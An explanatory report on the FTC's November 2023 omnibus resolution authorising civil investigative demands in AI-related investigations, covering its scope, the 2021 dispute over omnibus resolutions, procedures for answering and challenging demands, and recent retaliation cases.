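# The FTC's November 2023 resolution on compulsory process for AI investigations

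## How the FTC compels information and what an omnibus resolution changes

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a US agency that says its two primary missions are protecting competition and protecting consumers. On 21 November 2023 it voted 3-0 for a resolution that lets its staff use compulsory process for ten years to investigate products and services that use artificial intelligence (AI), or are claimed to use or detect it. Compulsory process means official demands for information that a court can order the recipient to obey. The FTC could already make such demands of AI companies but, as the National Law Review's *AI Enforcement Update* explains, staff must typically get a resolution from the Commission first, and the 2023 vote supplied one in advance for AI investigations in general.

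### The Commission, its staff and Section 5

Strictly speaking, "the Commission" means the commissioners who vote. The FTC Act, in the text on govinfo, gives them seven-year terms and allows no more than three from one political party. There were five commissioners in 2021. Staff lawyers and investigators run the cases, but the law does not allow them to exercise some of the agency's powers.

Most FTC investigations concern possible violations of Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition (the antitrust side of the agency's work) and unfair or deceptive acts or practices (the consumer side). In an overview of its powers, the FTC (2025) defines a deceptive practice as a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. An unfair practice is one that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably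 avoid and that no benefit to them or to competition outweighs. A false claim about what an AI product can do could clearly count as deceptive.

FTC investigations are nonpublic, and the agency ordinarily does not reveal that one exists. It may do so if the target has already disclosed the investigation in a press release or a public filing with another government body, or if the Commission decides that disclosure serves the public interest. Outsiders therefore tend to hear of a demand from the company that received it or from a later lawsuit, and they will never hear of many demands.

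### Voluntary requests, CIDs and 6(b) orders

Opening an investigation does not take a vote. Under the FTC's *Inquiries; Investigations; Compulsory Processes* (2024), the part of its procedural rules on investigations, the Commission has delegated limited authority to do this to senior officials in its two enforcement bureaus and its regional offices. What staff can do on their own is ask. They can send letters and questionnaires or interview people, and a company that declines breaks no order. (Anyone citing these rules should check the current text. The FTC approved amendments to its Rules of Practice in September 2026, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Amends Rules of Practice, Creates American Competition Enforcement Division* (2026).)

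Voluntary requests for information often aren't enough. The *Federal Trade Commission Operating Manual*, an internal guide that survives in a 2009 archive, lists reasons staff might give for seeking compulsory process: to avoid delay, to take testimony under oath, to get complete information from people who will not give it voluntarily, or to stop someone from destroying or withholding evidence.

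The usual instrument is the civil investigative demand (CID), a subpoena-like order that the FTC issues before any lawsuit. Section 20 of the FTC Act governs it, and appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* as section 57b-1. A CID can require the recipient to:

- produce documents
- hand over physical items
- write reports or answer questions
- give oral testimony

A civil investigative demand can combine several kinds of request. The Commission can send one to anyone it has "reason to believe" may have relevant material or information, including a supplier or customer of the company under investigation.

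Each civil investigative demand must state the conduct under investigation and the law that the conduct may violate. It must describe the documents it seeks clearly enough for the recipient to identify them, and set a return date by which the recipient must comply. The recipient answers questions in writing under oath and swears that it has produced everything the demand covers. The FTC cannot itself punish a recipient that refuses. It has to ask a federal district court to order compliance, and disobeying that order is contempt of court.

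Civil investigative demands (CIDs) overlap with ordinary subpoenas, which the FTC also uses in antitrust work. Both can compel existing documents and oral testimony, but only a CID can require the recipient to write something new. For example, a subpoena can obtain the test records an AI developer has kept, while a CID can also require the developer to write an account of how it tested a model. In investigations of unfair or deceptive practices, the CID is the only form of compulsory process the FTC's rules allow.

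Section 6(b) of the FTC Act allows the Commission to order a company to file a special report, with written answers about its organisation, business, conduct, practices and management. Like a CID, a 6(b) order is binding. A company that still has not answered thirty days after a notice of default owes a daily penalty. Unlike a CID, the Commission can use a 6(b) order for wide-ranging studies with no specific law-enforcement purpose, and it can publish parts of what it learns where that serves the public interest. The FTC cites its 2016 report on patent assertion entities, firms whose business is enforcing patents, as an example. In October 2026, the FTC (2026) began a newer industry study by ordering nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to supply information about personalised pricing and compensation.

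According to the FTC's manual, federal paperwork law can require the agency to get clearance from the White House budget office before putting identical questions to ten or more people or companies, but all civil investigative demands (CIDs) are exempt. Staff can therefore use CIDs to question a large number of companies in a law-enforcement investigation without waiting for clearance.

### The signature rule

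Resolutions are necessary because, under subsection 57b-1(i), the Commission can issue a subpoena or demand information only if the document is "signed by a Commissioner acting pursuant to a Commission resolution". The Commission also "shall not delegate the power" to sign to any other person. Staff can draft, argue for and serve a CID, but it is not valid if only a staff lawyer has signed it.

The rule requires two steps, and the argument over omnibus resolutions depends on the distinction between them. First, the full Commission must vote to adopt an investigational resolution, which authorises compulsory process and states the subject of the investigation. Then one commissioner must sign the demand for information.

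Subsection (i) sets no standard for how narrow that subject must be. Under the FTC manual, the statement of the subject may be brief, but a judge must be able to tell from it whether the investigation is within the Commission's authority and whether the material demanded is within the resolution's scope. A resolution can meet that test without naming a company.

### Two routes to a signed demand

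Staff without a resolution that already fits have to get one for the case. Vinson & Elkins' *Divided FTC Greenlights Wide-Ranging Investigations into Anticompetitive Conduct*, a law firm's note, describes two approvals, first from a majority of the commissioners and then from a single commissioner. The manual fills in the work around them:

1. Staff write a memorandum to the Commission, through their bureau director, with the legal theory, the facts known so far, the reasons for using compulsion and a summary of costs. They attach a draft resolution.
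2. The commissioners vote on the resolution.
3. Staff prepare the CID. Unless the Commission already has this information, they also explain what they need, why it is relevant and what it will cost the recipient to produce.
4. One commissioner signs.

After the vote, the full Commission normally does not take part in issuing individual demands. The manual makes exceptions for novel or important questions and for serious disagreement between staff and the commissioner handling the matter.

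An omnibus resolution covers a category of conduct or products, so staff don't need a new resolution for each target. The first two steps happen once, when the Commission adopts the resolution. For each new target, staff then check that the investigation fits the category, prepare the CID and take it to a commissioner to sign. The FTC said in 2021 that its Office of the Secretary assigns each demand to a commissioner, typically in rotation or by availability.

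Under an omnibus resolution, the FTC can compel a company to answer without every commissioner first considering that particular investigation. The recipient also learns less from the resolution. FTC rules treat a copy of the resolution as sufficient notice of the investigation's purpose, but an omnibus resolution may describe a field in which thousands of companies work. The civil investigative demand (CID) must still state the conduct at issue.

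Older FTC papers use slightly different terms. In the manual, an "omnibus" resolution covers an industry and should name specific targets where possible. A "blanket" resolution gives continuing authority, usually over a type of practice, and a "special" resolution names particular people or companies "and others". Today's omnibus resolutions are often closer to the manual's blanket resolutions.

### The resolutions of 2021

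The Commission had used omnibus resolutions before 2021, but that summer it adopted them much faster and on broader subjects. On 1 July it approved seven, each meant to last ten years. The FTC listed their subjects as repeat offenders, technology companies and digital platforms, healthcare businesses, harms to workers and small businesses, harms related to the COVID-19 pandemic, and proposed and completed mergers (covered by two resolutions). Chair Lina Khan and Commissioners Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter voted for the resolutions, and Commissioners Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson voted against them.

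On 14 September the FTC announced eight more, again for ten years and again by 3-2:

- practices affecting service members and veterans
- practices affecting children
- bias in algorithms and biometrics
- deceptive and manipulative conduct on the internet
- restrictions on repair
- abuse of intellectual property
- common directors, officers and ownership among competitors
- monopolisation

All five commissioners agreed to make the texts public.

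So the Commission had an omnibus resolution on algorithms more than two years before the one on AI. Its scope is unclear because descriptions of it differ. In its release, the FTC refers to allegations of bias, but the two dissenters, in a footnote listing all fifteen resolutions, describe this one as covering prohibited conduct related to "any algorithm or biometrics", which would be much broader. The internet resolution could also cover many AI products, since companies sell and advertise them online. A CID to an AI company after November 2023 therefore need not rest on the AI resolution, and the subject of an investigation is weak evidence of which resolution staff used.

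In 2022 the Commission added a resolution on collusion, again by 3-2, with Phillips and Wilson dissenting, according to Hogan Lovells' *FTC expands its powers to investigate proposed mergers*. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process in Nonpublic Investigations of Collusive Practices* shows how little such a document needs to contain. A single sentence sets its scope, covering "any persons, partnerships, corporations, or others" who may have invited, joined or facilitated collusion with another market participant, in violation of Section 5 or any other law or rule the FTC enforces. It names no company or industry. The collusion resolution is at least limited to a kind of wrongdoing, whereas the AI resolution is defined by a kind of product, most of whose makers have presumably done nothing wrong.

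### The dispute over oversight

*Dissenting Remarks of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips* (2021) argues against the July resolutions. Phillips read the signature rule as Congress's decision to give this power to the Commission, not to staff or a single commissioner. He argued that an omnibus resolution would let the chair, or a commissioner the chair selects, start a major investigation alone. He expected more mistakes, overreach and politically motivated decisions, whichever party held the majority. He also doubted that there was a problem to fix, because in his experience the Commission almost always approved compulsory process. The one exception he could recall was an unusual request that raised serious questions about the agency's authority.

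Phillips also objected to the wording of five of the seven resolutions, which covered "collusive, coercive, predatory, exploitative, or exclusionary" acts, among others. He thought the list went beyond what Section 5 lets the FTC investigate and moved to replace it with the statute's own language.

By September, Phillips and Wilson (2021) were dissenting more bluntly, asking "What's left?" in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips and Christine S. Wilson*. They said the fifteen resolutions had removed the full Commission's decision from essentially all antitrust investigations and many others.

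In *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* (2021), which Slaughter joined, Khan replied for the majority that omnibus resolutions remove hurdles that slow staff down. She said the agency had few people to spare, with headcount at about two thirds of its level at the start of the Reagan administration and merger filings at record levels. She called omnibus resolutions a "mainstay". The FTC had 56 of them before she arrived, many adopted with votes from both parties, and one covered any product or service sold to older Americans. Commissioners retain oversight because one of them must still sign every subpoena, they can get briefings on investigations, and no enforcement action goes ahead without a majority.

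Phillips and Wilson replied that the earlier resolutions cited as precedent were generally much narrower, and that virtually all of them applied only to consumer protection, where investigations are usually simpler and cheaper than in antitrust.

Khan was right that the signature remains, but this does not really answer the dissenters' objection. The statute requires both a signature and a resolution, and they were objecting to what had happened to the resolution. The majority vote before a lawsuit is a stronger safeguard, though it comes late for a company that has already paid lawyers to search its files and may never be sued. Phillips's own experience weakens his case. If the Commission nearly always said yes, the vote was probably not stopping many bad investigations, though it may have made staff prepare more carefully, which is harder to observe. It is also unclear how much time the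 change saved, because neither side gave a figure for how long staff had been waiting for a vote.

The objection applies only partly to the AI resolution. Phillips was most concerned about expensive antitrust investigations and much less concerned about narrow consumer protection resolutions. The AI resolution is not narrow, and according to the National Law Review note, it can be used for both kinds of investigation.

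## What the AI resolution covers, how long it lasts and why it was adopted

An investigation falls within the AI resolution (FTC File No. 2323087) only if the resolution covers both the product or service and the suspected conduct.

### Products and services

The resolution covers products and services that:

- use AI
- result from the use of AI
- purport to use AI
- purport to detect AI

An online lender offers a service that uses AI if a model decides who gets a loan. A travel guide written by a language model results from AI, even though the book contains none. The resolution covers a product that "purports" to use AI if the seller claims it does, whether or not the claim is true. Detectors include tools schools buy to check whether a student or a chatbot wrote an essay.

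The resolution therefore affects all companies that develop AI, offer AI products or claim to offer them, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC authorizes use of compulsory process in artificial intelligence investigations* (2023). *Federal Trade Commission* (2023), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the scope more broadly as "anything remotely connected to artificial intelligence". This is probably an overstatement, since the investigation must concern a product or service of one of the four kinds. For example, a furniture maker does not sell AI products just because its accountants draft emails with a chatbot.

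These limits apply to the subject of the investigation, not to who can receive a CID. Under this resolution, the FTC could demand an AI company's billing records from a payment processor that has never sold anything involving AI.

### Conduct and laws

The resolution lists eight kinds of conduct: unfair, deceptive, anticompetitive, collusive, coercive, predatory, exploitative and exclusionary. "Unfair" and "deceptive" are the usual consumer protection terms. "Anticompetitive", "collusive", "predatory" and "exclusionary" belong mainly to antitrust, and "coercive" and "exploitative" could describe how a company treats either customers or competitors. Staff in either field can therefore use the resolution, for example to examine a false claim about a chatbot or an exclusive contract for the chips that run it.

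Commissioner Phillips had objected to the last five words on the list when they appeared in the 2021 resolutions. Their effect is limited because the conduct must also be a possible violation of a law. Staff who suspect exploitation, for example, still need a legal theory, because being "exploitative" is not an offence in itself.

The resolution covers Section 5 and every other statute and rule that the FTC enforces. National Law Review's *FTC Approves Compulsory Process for AI-related Products and Services* (2023) gives two examples, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. The first could apply to an AI tool that screens tenants using their credit histories, and the second to a talking toy that records children. However, the resolution cannot expand the FTC's jurisdiction. For example, the FTC Act excludes most banks from that jurisdiction, even when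 they use AI.

The investigation also covers whether it would be in the public interest for the FTC to seek monetary relief. This gives staff a reason to ask about sales, prices, refunds and numbers of customers, information they would need in order to estimate what consumers lost. Whether the FTC can obtain money still depends on which law the company broke and what remedies that law allows.

### The definition of AI

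Congress defined AI in a January 2021 law, and the definition appears in section 9401(3) of Title 15 of the U.S. Code (*National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, 2024). The FTC's definition, as given in its announcement of the resolution, resembles that one but is looser in three places.

| | U.S. Code, section 9401(3) | FTC announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | AI "means a machine-based system" | AI "includes, but is not limited to, machine-based systems" |
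| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "a set of defined objectives" |
| What the system can do | Make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments | The same |
| How it does it | Uses machine and human-based inputs to perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options | No equivalent |

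The most important difference between the definitions is in their opening words. The statute uses "means", so a system that lacks one of the listed features is not AI under the statute. The FTC's description is only an example because it follows "includes, but is not limited to". A company therefore cannot avoid the FTC's definition just by showing that its product makes no predictions, recommendations or decisions, since the product may be another kind of AI. The remaining limit is the ordinary meaning of "artificial intelligence", which is not very precise.

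Leaving out "human-defined" removes a possible argument that the resolution doesn't cover systems that set some of their own goals or take them from another machine. The FTC did not explain the omission in its announcement, and the omission may have had no particular purpose.

The statute's second sentence, on how a system works, probably does more than the first to exclude ordinary software. Many simple programs make "decisions" in some sense, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating, but far fewer build models from what they perceive and draw inferences from those models. Because the FTC's definition omits that sentence, it could literally cover much software that nobody calls AI.

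The announcement is only a summary, so a lawyer arguing about a borderline product should work from the resolution itself.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a company sells subscriptions to a chatbot and promises never to use customers' conversations for advertising, but staff suspect that it does. The resolution clearly covers an investigation, because the product uses AI and breaking the promise would be deceptive. It would also clearly cover an investigation into whether the company makes subscriptions unfairly hard to cancel, because the chatbot is an AI product and the resolution does not require the AI to have caused the harm.

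The resolution covers deceptive claims about services that only purport to use AI. For example, a firm might charge $20,000 to set up an online shop and promise that its AI will choose the stock, set the prices and earn the buyer $5,000 a month, when it actually uses no AI and has a few contractors copy listings from another website. Staff do not need to know at the start whether the AI is real, because they can use a civil investigative demand (CID) to find out.

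Suppose a company sells a payroll program that applies published tax tables, and its advertising does not mention AI. FTC staff suspect that the program adds hidden fees. This case most naturally falls outside the AI resolution, even though the fees may be illegal. Staff could argue that the program makes "decisions" for "defined objectives", but on that reading almost any program would be AI, and the resolution's reference to AI would exclude very little. They would do better to use another resolution that fits, perhaps the 2021 one on deceptive conduct on the internet, or ask the Commission for a new one. If the company later added an "AI assistant", staff could much more easily investigate the new version under the AI resolution.

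### Ten years, and what survives them

The Commission issued the resolution on 21 November 2023, and it authorizes compulsory process until 21 November 2033. Civil investigative demands issued before then remain binding, and the FTC can still ask a court to enforce them.

This is standard FTC drafting. A similar clause in *Omnibus Resolutions P859900* provides that expiry "shall not limit or terminate the investigation or the legal effect" of demands issued during the ten years. The clause also authorises the FTC to file enforcement actions after expiry and to continue those already under way.

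Suppose a commissioner signs a CID on 1 November 2033 with a return date in December. The recipient must still comply, and if it refuses, the FTC can go to court in 2034. But if staff read the answers in January and want to compel more documents, the FTC can no longer issue a new CID under the AI resolution. The investigation may continue through voluntary requests or under another resolution.

### The FTC's reasons

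The FTC said the resolution would make it easier for staff to issue civil investigative demands. It acknowledged that AI has many beneficial uses but said that people can also use it to harm consumers through fraud, deception, privacy infringements and other unfair practices. It was also concerned about competition, because one company or a few might control the essential inputs or technologies that underpin AI. It did not name these inputs, though they presumably include chips, computing power and data.

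The practical reason is plausible, but the agency did not mention any investigation delayed by the lack of an AI resolution. It had sent OpenAI a CID before the vote, as the National Law Review noted.

The FTC also said that the resolution retained "the Commission's authority to determine when CIDs are issued". O'Neill, Waldmann Agarwal and Martinez point out in *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* that, in practice, a CID needs only one commissioner's approval, not a majority's. Crowell & Moring's alert wrongly describes the resolution as expanding staff's own authority to authorise CIDs.

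### What law firms made of it

Law firms quickly suggested wider motives. Proskauer's *New FTC Resolution Confirms Commission's Intent to Regulate AI* describes the vote as the agency keeping a promise to "use every tool" against AI harms. Consumer Finance Monitor said the vote signaled that the FTC planned to focus on regulating AI, and predicted investigations into misleading AI advertising in particular. These firms advise companies that might receive a CID, so they have some incentive to make the news sound important. Still, a ten-year resolution on AI is reasonable evidence that the FTC expected to investigate many AI products. It is weaker evidence that the FTC planned to regulate AI by writing new rules, since the resolution only helps the agency investigate violations of existing ones.

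Several firms also connected the resolution with President Biden's executive order on AI, issued three weeks earlier, on 30 October 2023. Crowell & Moring noted that the resolution came "on the heels of" the order, and the National Law Review placed it within the administration's broader push on AI safety and security.

The wording gives this some support. The order, which the U.S. Code reprints, describes generative AI as producing "images, videos, audio, text, and other digital content". The same phrase appears in the FTC announcement, whose writer had probably read the order or used the same source. But the order did not require the resolution. Its definition of "agency" excludes independent regulatory agencies such as the FTC, which it only encouraged to consider using their existing powers. The FTC did not cite the order among its reasons.

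### The 3-0 vote

The FTC's three commissioners in November 2023, Chair Lina Khan, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, approved the resolution unanimously. All three were Democrats. The Commission's other two seats, previously held by Republicans, were vacant. According to Legal Dive, Noah Phillips resigned in late 2022 and Christine Wilson left in early 2023, both for private law firms.

President Biden nominated two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, as commissioners on 11 July 2023, according to the FTC. Their confirmations stalled for months, partly because Senator Josh Hawley had placed a hold on them, according to Freshfields' *Senate Confirms Two New FTC Commissioners, Restoring Agency to Five Members*. The Senate confirmed them on 7 March 2024, more than three months after the FTC voted on the AI resolution.

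So the 3-0 vote is not evidence of bipartisan support. Given their earlier dissents, Phillips and Wilson might well have opposed this resolution too, at least where it covers antitrust. It is harder to guess how Ferguson and Holyoak would have voted.

### Whether it is still in force

As of 5 December 2026, no known public record showed that the Commission had amended, replaced or rescinded the resolution, so it appears to be in force with its original text. The Commission can change an omnibus resolution by another vote. In 2022 it voted 3-2 to revise one that it had approved the year before (French and Sokler, 2022, *FTC Shift In Compulsory Process Lends Staff More Clout*).

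The change of administration in 2025 put other FTC work on AI under review. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes President Trump's January 2025 order that agencies review actions taken under Biden's order and, where necessary, suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with the new policy. The resolution does not appear to be such an action, because it rests on the FTC's own statute.

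In July 2025, the AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, as well as investigations begun under the previous administration, to avoid unduly burdening AI innovation. That list does not include investigational resolutions, but the review could still end an investigation that relied on the AI resolution without changing the resolution.

DiResta finds that the agency now concentrates on false claims about AI products and is less willing to treat a tool as unlawful because someone might misuse it. This shift reflects the agency's choice of which cases to bring. The resolution permits investigations but does not require any, so a future Commission could return to broader legal theories under the same text.

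Under its current chair, Ferguson, the Commission has also adopted a separate resolution on AI companions, the *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies*. It has a different file number and is narrower, covering only how companies that offer these products advertise them, keep them safe and handle data. Its stated purpose is to collect information, whereas the 2023 resolution is for investigating whether someone has broken the law. This difference probably explains why the Commission adopted a new resolution for products that the old one already covered. The new resolution is no reason to think that the old one has lapsed. The FTC still sends CIDs to AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026, but Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, does not identify which resolution authorized them.

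## How a demand under the resolution is issued, answered and challenged

A commissioner must sign each civil investigative demand (CID) issued under the AI resolution, so staff cannot issue one on their own. Several accounts get this wrong. Womble Bond Dickinson's *FTC Approves Use of CIDs in Nonpublic Investigations of AI Products* describes the resolution as granting staff "authority to issue civil investigative demands", and ExecutiveGov made the same mistake. A recipient should check that a commissioner signed the CID and that the FTC issued it before the resolution expired.

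The rest of the procedure comes from section 57b-1, which Counsel Stack reproduces in full, and from the FTC's own rules. The deadlines below come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023). A later amendment, the FTC's *Revisions to Rules of Practice*, let two more officials adjust the terms of a demand but did not change the standard deadlines. These texts predate the amendments of September 2026, so anyone with a pending demand should confirm each deadline.

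### Drafting and service

Staff first check that the resolution covers the investigation. Suppose a company claims that its software identifies 99% of AI-written essays, and staff suspect that the real figure is much lower. The resolution covers the software because it purports to detect AI, and a false accuracy claim would be deceptive under Section 5. The civil investigative demand (CID) must state the suspected conduct and the law it may violate, and must name a custodian, the FTC employee who will keep the material. If the CID demands testimony, it must also give a date, time and place.

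Under the eCFR's *Miscellaneous Rules*, staff can serve a CID only by the methods in the statute: handing it to an executive officer or authorised agent, delivering it to the company's principal office, or sending it there by registered or certified mail. Email does not count as service. Service is complete on delivery. Staff can also serve a company outside the United States, using the rules for serving court papers abroad. The federal district court in Washington, D.C. can then hear a dispute about compliance if the company has enough connection with the United States to satisfy due process.

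### Preserving records and conferring with staff

Once the CID arrives, the company should stop any manual or automatic deletion of material it might have to produce. For the essay checker, that probably includes old versions of the model, test results, customer complaints and drafts of advertisements. If FTC staff stop writing to the company without closing the investigation, it must keep preserving material for the FTC until twelve months after their last written communication. It may have to keep the records longer for other reasons, such as a private lawsuit.

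The company must confer with staff, in person or by telephone, within 14 days of receiving the CID or before the deadline for a petition to quash, whichever comes first. It must include people who know its records and, if there is a problem with electronic data, someone who knows how to retrieve it. A senior FTC official can excuse the company from conferring or allow up to 30 more days.

The Commission will not consider a petition to quash from a recipient that never conferred with staff, and except in extraordinary circumstances it will consider only issues that the recipient raised with them. The recipient's lawyers therefore have about two weeks to work out their objections, including those that staff will certainly reject.

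Conferring can also make a petition unnecessary. The FTC says it routinely works with recipients to narrow or defer requests. The essay-checking company might offer a sample of the essays it has scanned, or produce its test results first and its emails later. It should get any agreement in writing from a bureau director or another official with authority to change the terms, because a staff lawyer's spoken agreement is not enough. The same officials can extend the time to comply or to petition.

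### Answering

A company that complies must answer each question separately and fully or give its reasons for objecting. It can withhold privileged material, such as confidential legal advice, but must list each withheld document in a log by the date set for production. The log gives each document's date, authors and recipients, and the facts that support the claim of privilege.

If staff want testimony from the company itself, they describe the topics and the company chooses who will speak for it. Those people must learn the information reasonably available to the company, and their answers bind the company. A witness can bring a lawyer, who can object on the record. A witness can refuse to answer only by claiming a constitutional or other legal right or privilege, and the FTC can ask a court to compel an answer.

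### Petitioning the Commission and going to court

A company that wants the Commission to cancel or narrow the CID must file a petition to quash within 20 days of service, or before the return date if that is sooner. The petition can be up to 5,000 words and must contain every factual and legal objection, with supporting evidence. The company's lawyer also signs a statement listing each conference with staff and what remains in dispute. Staff can send the Commission a reply without showing it to the company.

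A timely petition to limit or quash a civil investigative demand (CID) pauses the deadline only for the parts the company challenges. If it challenges only question 7, it must still answer questions 1 to 6 by the original date.

A petition also makes the investigation public, because the FTC puts both the petition and the ruling on the public record. The company can ask the FTC to keep particular passages confidential, but it must justify the request and file a redacted public version at the same time. If it marks the petition confidential without doing both, the FTC will reject the petition, and the time to comply will keep running. A company that has told nobody about the investigation therefore has a good reason to settle its differences with FTC staff.

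The Commission has 40 days to rule. If it denies any part of the petition, it sets a new return date. The rules contain no provision for a late ruling.

If the company still refuses after the return date has passed, the FTC's general counsel can ask a federal district court to order it to comply. The general counsel can file in any district where the company is located or does business. The company can raise its objections in court and appeal a final order. Courts have often refused to hear objections that a recipient never put to the Commission, so skipping the petition and waiting for the lawsuit is risky.

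### A demand served nineteen days before expiry

Suppose a commissioner signs the CID to the essay checker on Monday 31 October 2033, with a return date of Friday 2 December. A courier delivers it to the company's head office on Wednesday 2 November. Under the FTC's counting rule, day one is the next business day, 3 November. Weekends and holidays count in any period longer than seven days, but if the last day falls on a weekend or holiday, the period runs to the next business day.

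| Event | Period | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Last day to confer | 14 days from receipt | Wednesday 16 November 2033 |
| Resolution expires | Ten years from adoption | Monday 21 November 2033 |
| Last day to petition | 20 days from service | Tuesday 22 November 2033 |
| Original return date | Stated in the CID | Friday 2 December 2033 |
| Last day for the Commission to rule, if the company petitions on 22 November | 40 days from filing | Tuesday 3 January 2034 |

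The ruling is due on Tuesday 3 January because the fortieth day after 22 November is Sunday 1 January and the Monday is a public holiday. To be safe, the company should get its petition to the FTC by 5 p.m. Eastern Time, since the FTC treats many documents that arrive later as filed the next business day.

The company's deadline to petition falls a day after the resolution expires, but the expiry does not help the company, because the resolution's survival clause keeps demands issued before that date in force. If the Commission denied the petition on 3 January and set a new return date of 17 January, the company would have to answer by 17 January.

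Staff could also agree in December to accept fewer documents, because narrowing a CID does not mean issuing another one.

### What the courts ask

The basic test comes from *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), in which the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order requiring salt producers to report on their compliance with an earlier order. A demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency does not need evidence of a violation first and can investigate just to check that a company is obeying the law.

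The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit applied that test in *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), a dispute over subpoenas about natural gas reserves. The FTC's consumer protection bureau, commenting on another agency's demands, summarised the result as requiring a court to enforce a demand for "reasonably relevant" information unless producing it would be "unduly burdensome". The court also held that relevance is measured against the purpose stated in the resolution, and that the recipient must prove the burden.

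In *FTC v. Invention Submission Corp.*, which the same court decided in 1992, a company that promoted inventions argued that its financial information was irrelevant to an investigation of possible misrepresentations. The court enforced the CID, saying that a resolution can define an investigation quite generally and that judges should accept the FTC's view of what is relevant unless it is obviously wrong.

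Courts defer heavily to the FTC on its demands. The agency's own consumer protection bureau concluded that "good government" therefore requires the FTC to restrain itself when it drafts and issues them.

### Four ordinary objections

**The demand falls outside the resolution.** The breadth of the AI resolution weakens this objection more than any other. A resolution limited to false accuracy claims by AI detectors would let the essay checker's maker object to questions about cancelling subscriptions or about exclusive contracts with schools, but the AI resolution covers both subjects. A company's best argument is that its product does not belong in any of the four categories, but the open-ended definition of AI makes that difficult for most software companies to show.

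**The demand gives too little notice of the suspected conduct.** Staff might only refer the company to the attached resolution. The FTC would then cite its rule that the attached copy is sufficient notice of purpose. But the rule and the statute separately entitle a company under investigation to know the nature of the suspected acts and the applicable law. A resolution that lists eight kinds of misconduct and every law the FTC enforces doesn't identify which of the essay checker's practices concern staff.

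This objection has some precedent. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit refused to enforce a CID from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to an accreditor of for-profit colleges, because the CID did not adequately describe the conduct under investigation. The statute that authorized that CID has nearly the same notice requirement as the FTC's. Still, staff can usually defeat the objection with one or two specific sentences in the CID, and a judge used to broad FTC resolutions may accept less detail.

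A recipient may object that the requested material is irrelevant. The wider the subject of an investigation, the more material is relevant to it. Test results and customer complaints are clearly relevant to the essay checker's accuracy claim, and sales figures are relevant because the resolution covers possible monetary relief. A request for employees' health insurance records would be much harder to defend.

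A company can object that a demand is unduly burdensome. This objection depends more on the company's circumstances than on the resolution. Courts expect an investigation to cause some trouble and expense, and under Texaco the company must show that compliance would unduly disrupt or seriously hinder its normal business. A general complaint about cost will fail, but an engineer's sworn statement that retrieving 40 million essays would take the service offline for two weeks might succeed. It might also persuade staff to accept a sample before anyone files a petition.

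As of 5 December 2026, no known petition to quash on the FTC's public record attached the AI resolution or disputed its scope, so there was no known Commission ruling on the resolution's limits. Law firms that wrote about the resolution would probably have noticed such a petition. Staff may still have used the resolution, because a company can comply with a demand or negotiate over it without any public filing.

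### Retaliation

A demand can pass the Morton Salt test and still violate the First Amendment if the FTC issued it to punish someone for speaking. The challenger generally has to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech caused the response. Challengers made this argument in two recent disputes over CIDs from an FTC investigation of advertising boycotts, which was unrelated to the AI resolution.

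Media Matters, a nonprofit that often clashes with conservative figures, reported in November 2023 that advertisements for major brands had appeared next to pro-Nazi posts on X. Several companies paused their advertising. The FTC sent Media Matters a CID in May 2025, and the nonprofit sued in June without waiting for the FTC to seek enforcement. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the CID on 15 August. She thought Media Matters would probably be able to show that the FTC would not have issued the CID without a retaliatory motive (Chen and Moore, 2025, *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*).

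On 23 October 2025, the D.C. Circuit voted 2-1 to deny the FTC's request to suspend the injunction during its appeal. The majority noted that the CID did not state "what, if any, law Media Matters was being investigated for possibly violating", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025). Judge Justin Walker dissented and called the evidence of retaliation "sparse", as Today's General Counsel's *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight* reported.

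The majority's remark is relevant to staff who use the AI resolution. A vague CID might survive an ordinary objection about notice but still hurt the FTC in a retaliation case, because it is harder to believe that the agency was pursuing a violation if it never specified the violation.

The Media Matters case ended without a final ruling. The FTC withdrew the CID on 16 April 2026, saying that its settlement with three advertising companies had resolved the issues. On 4 May, Media Matters dropped its lawsuit and announced that the FTC had agreed never to send it a "substantially similar" demand.

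NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news outlets, cooperated for longer. It received its CID on 20 May 2025, produced more than 41,000 pages and took part in at least ten sessions with the FTC. It petitioned on 16 January 2026, about seven months after the standard 20-day deadline, so staff had presumably extended it. It also sued in February.

A petition to quash is unlikely to succeed when the official accused of retaliation helps decide it. The Commission denied NewsGuard's petition in March. Ferguson wrote the *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, even though NewsGuard's retaliation claim relied partly on his own public attacks. In November 2024, before he became chair, he had written on X that NewsGuard "led collusive ad-boycotts".

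NewsGuard did no better in the district court, where Judge Dabney Friedrich heard the case on 4 March 2026. She called the boycott demands "exceedingly broad", according to the headline on Law360's *NewsGuard Technologies v. Federal Trade Commission et al* (2026). But she doubted that NewsGuard had suffered irreparable harm, or that a CID was an enforcement action it could challenge, according to Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation*.

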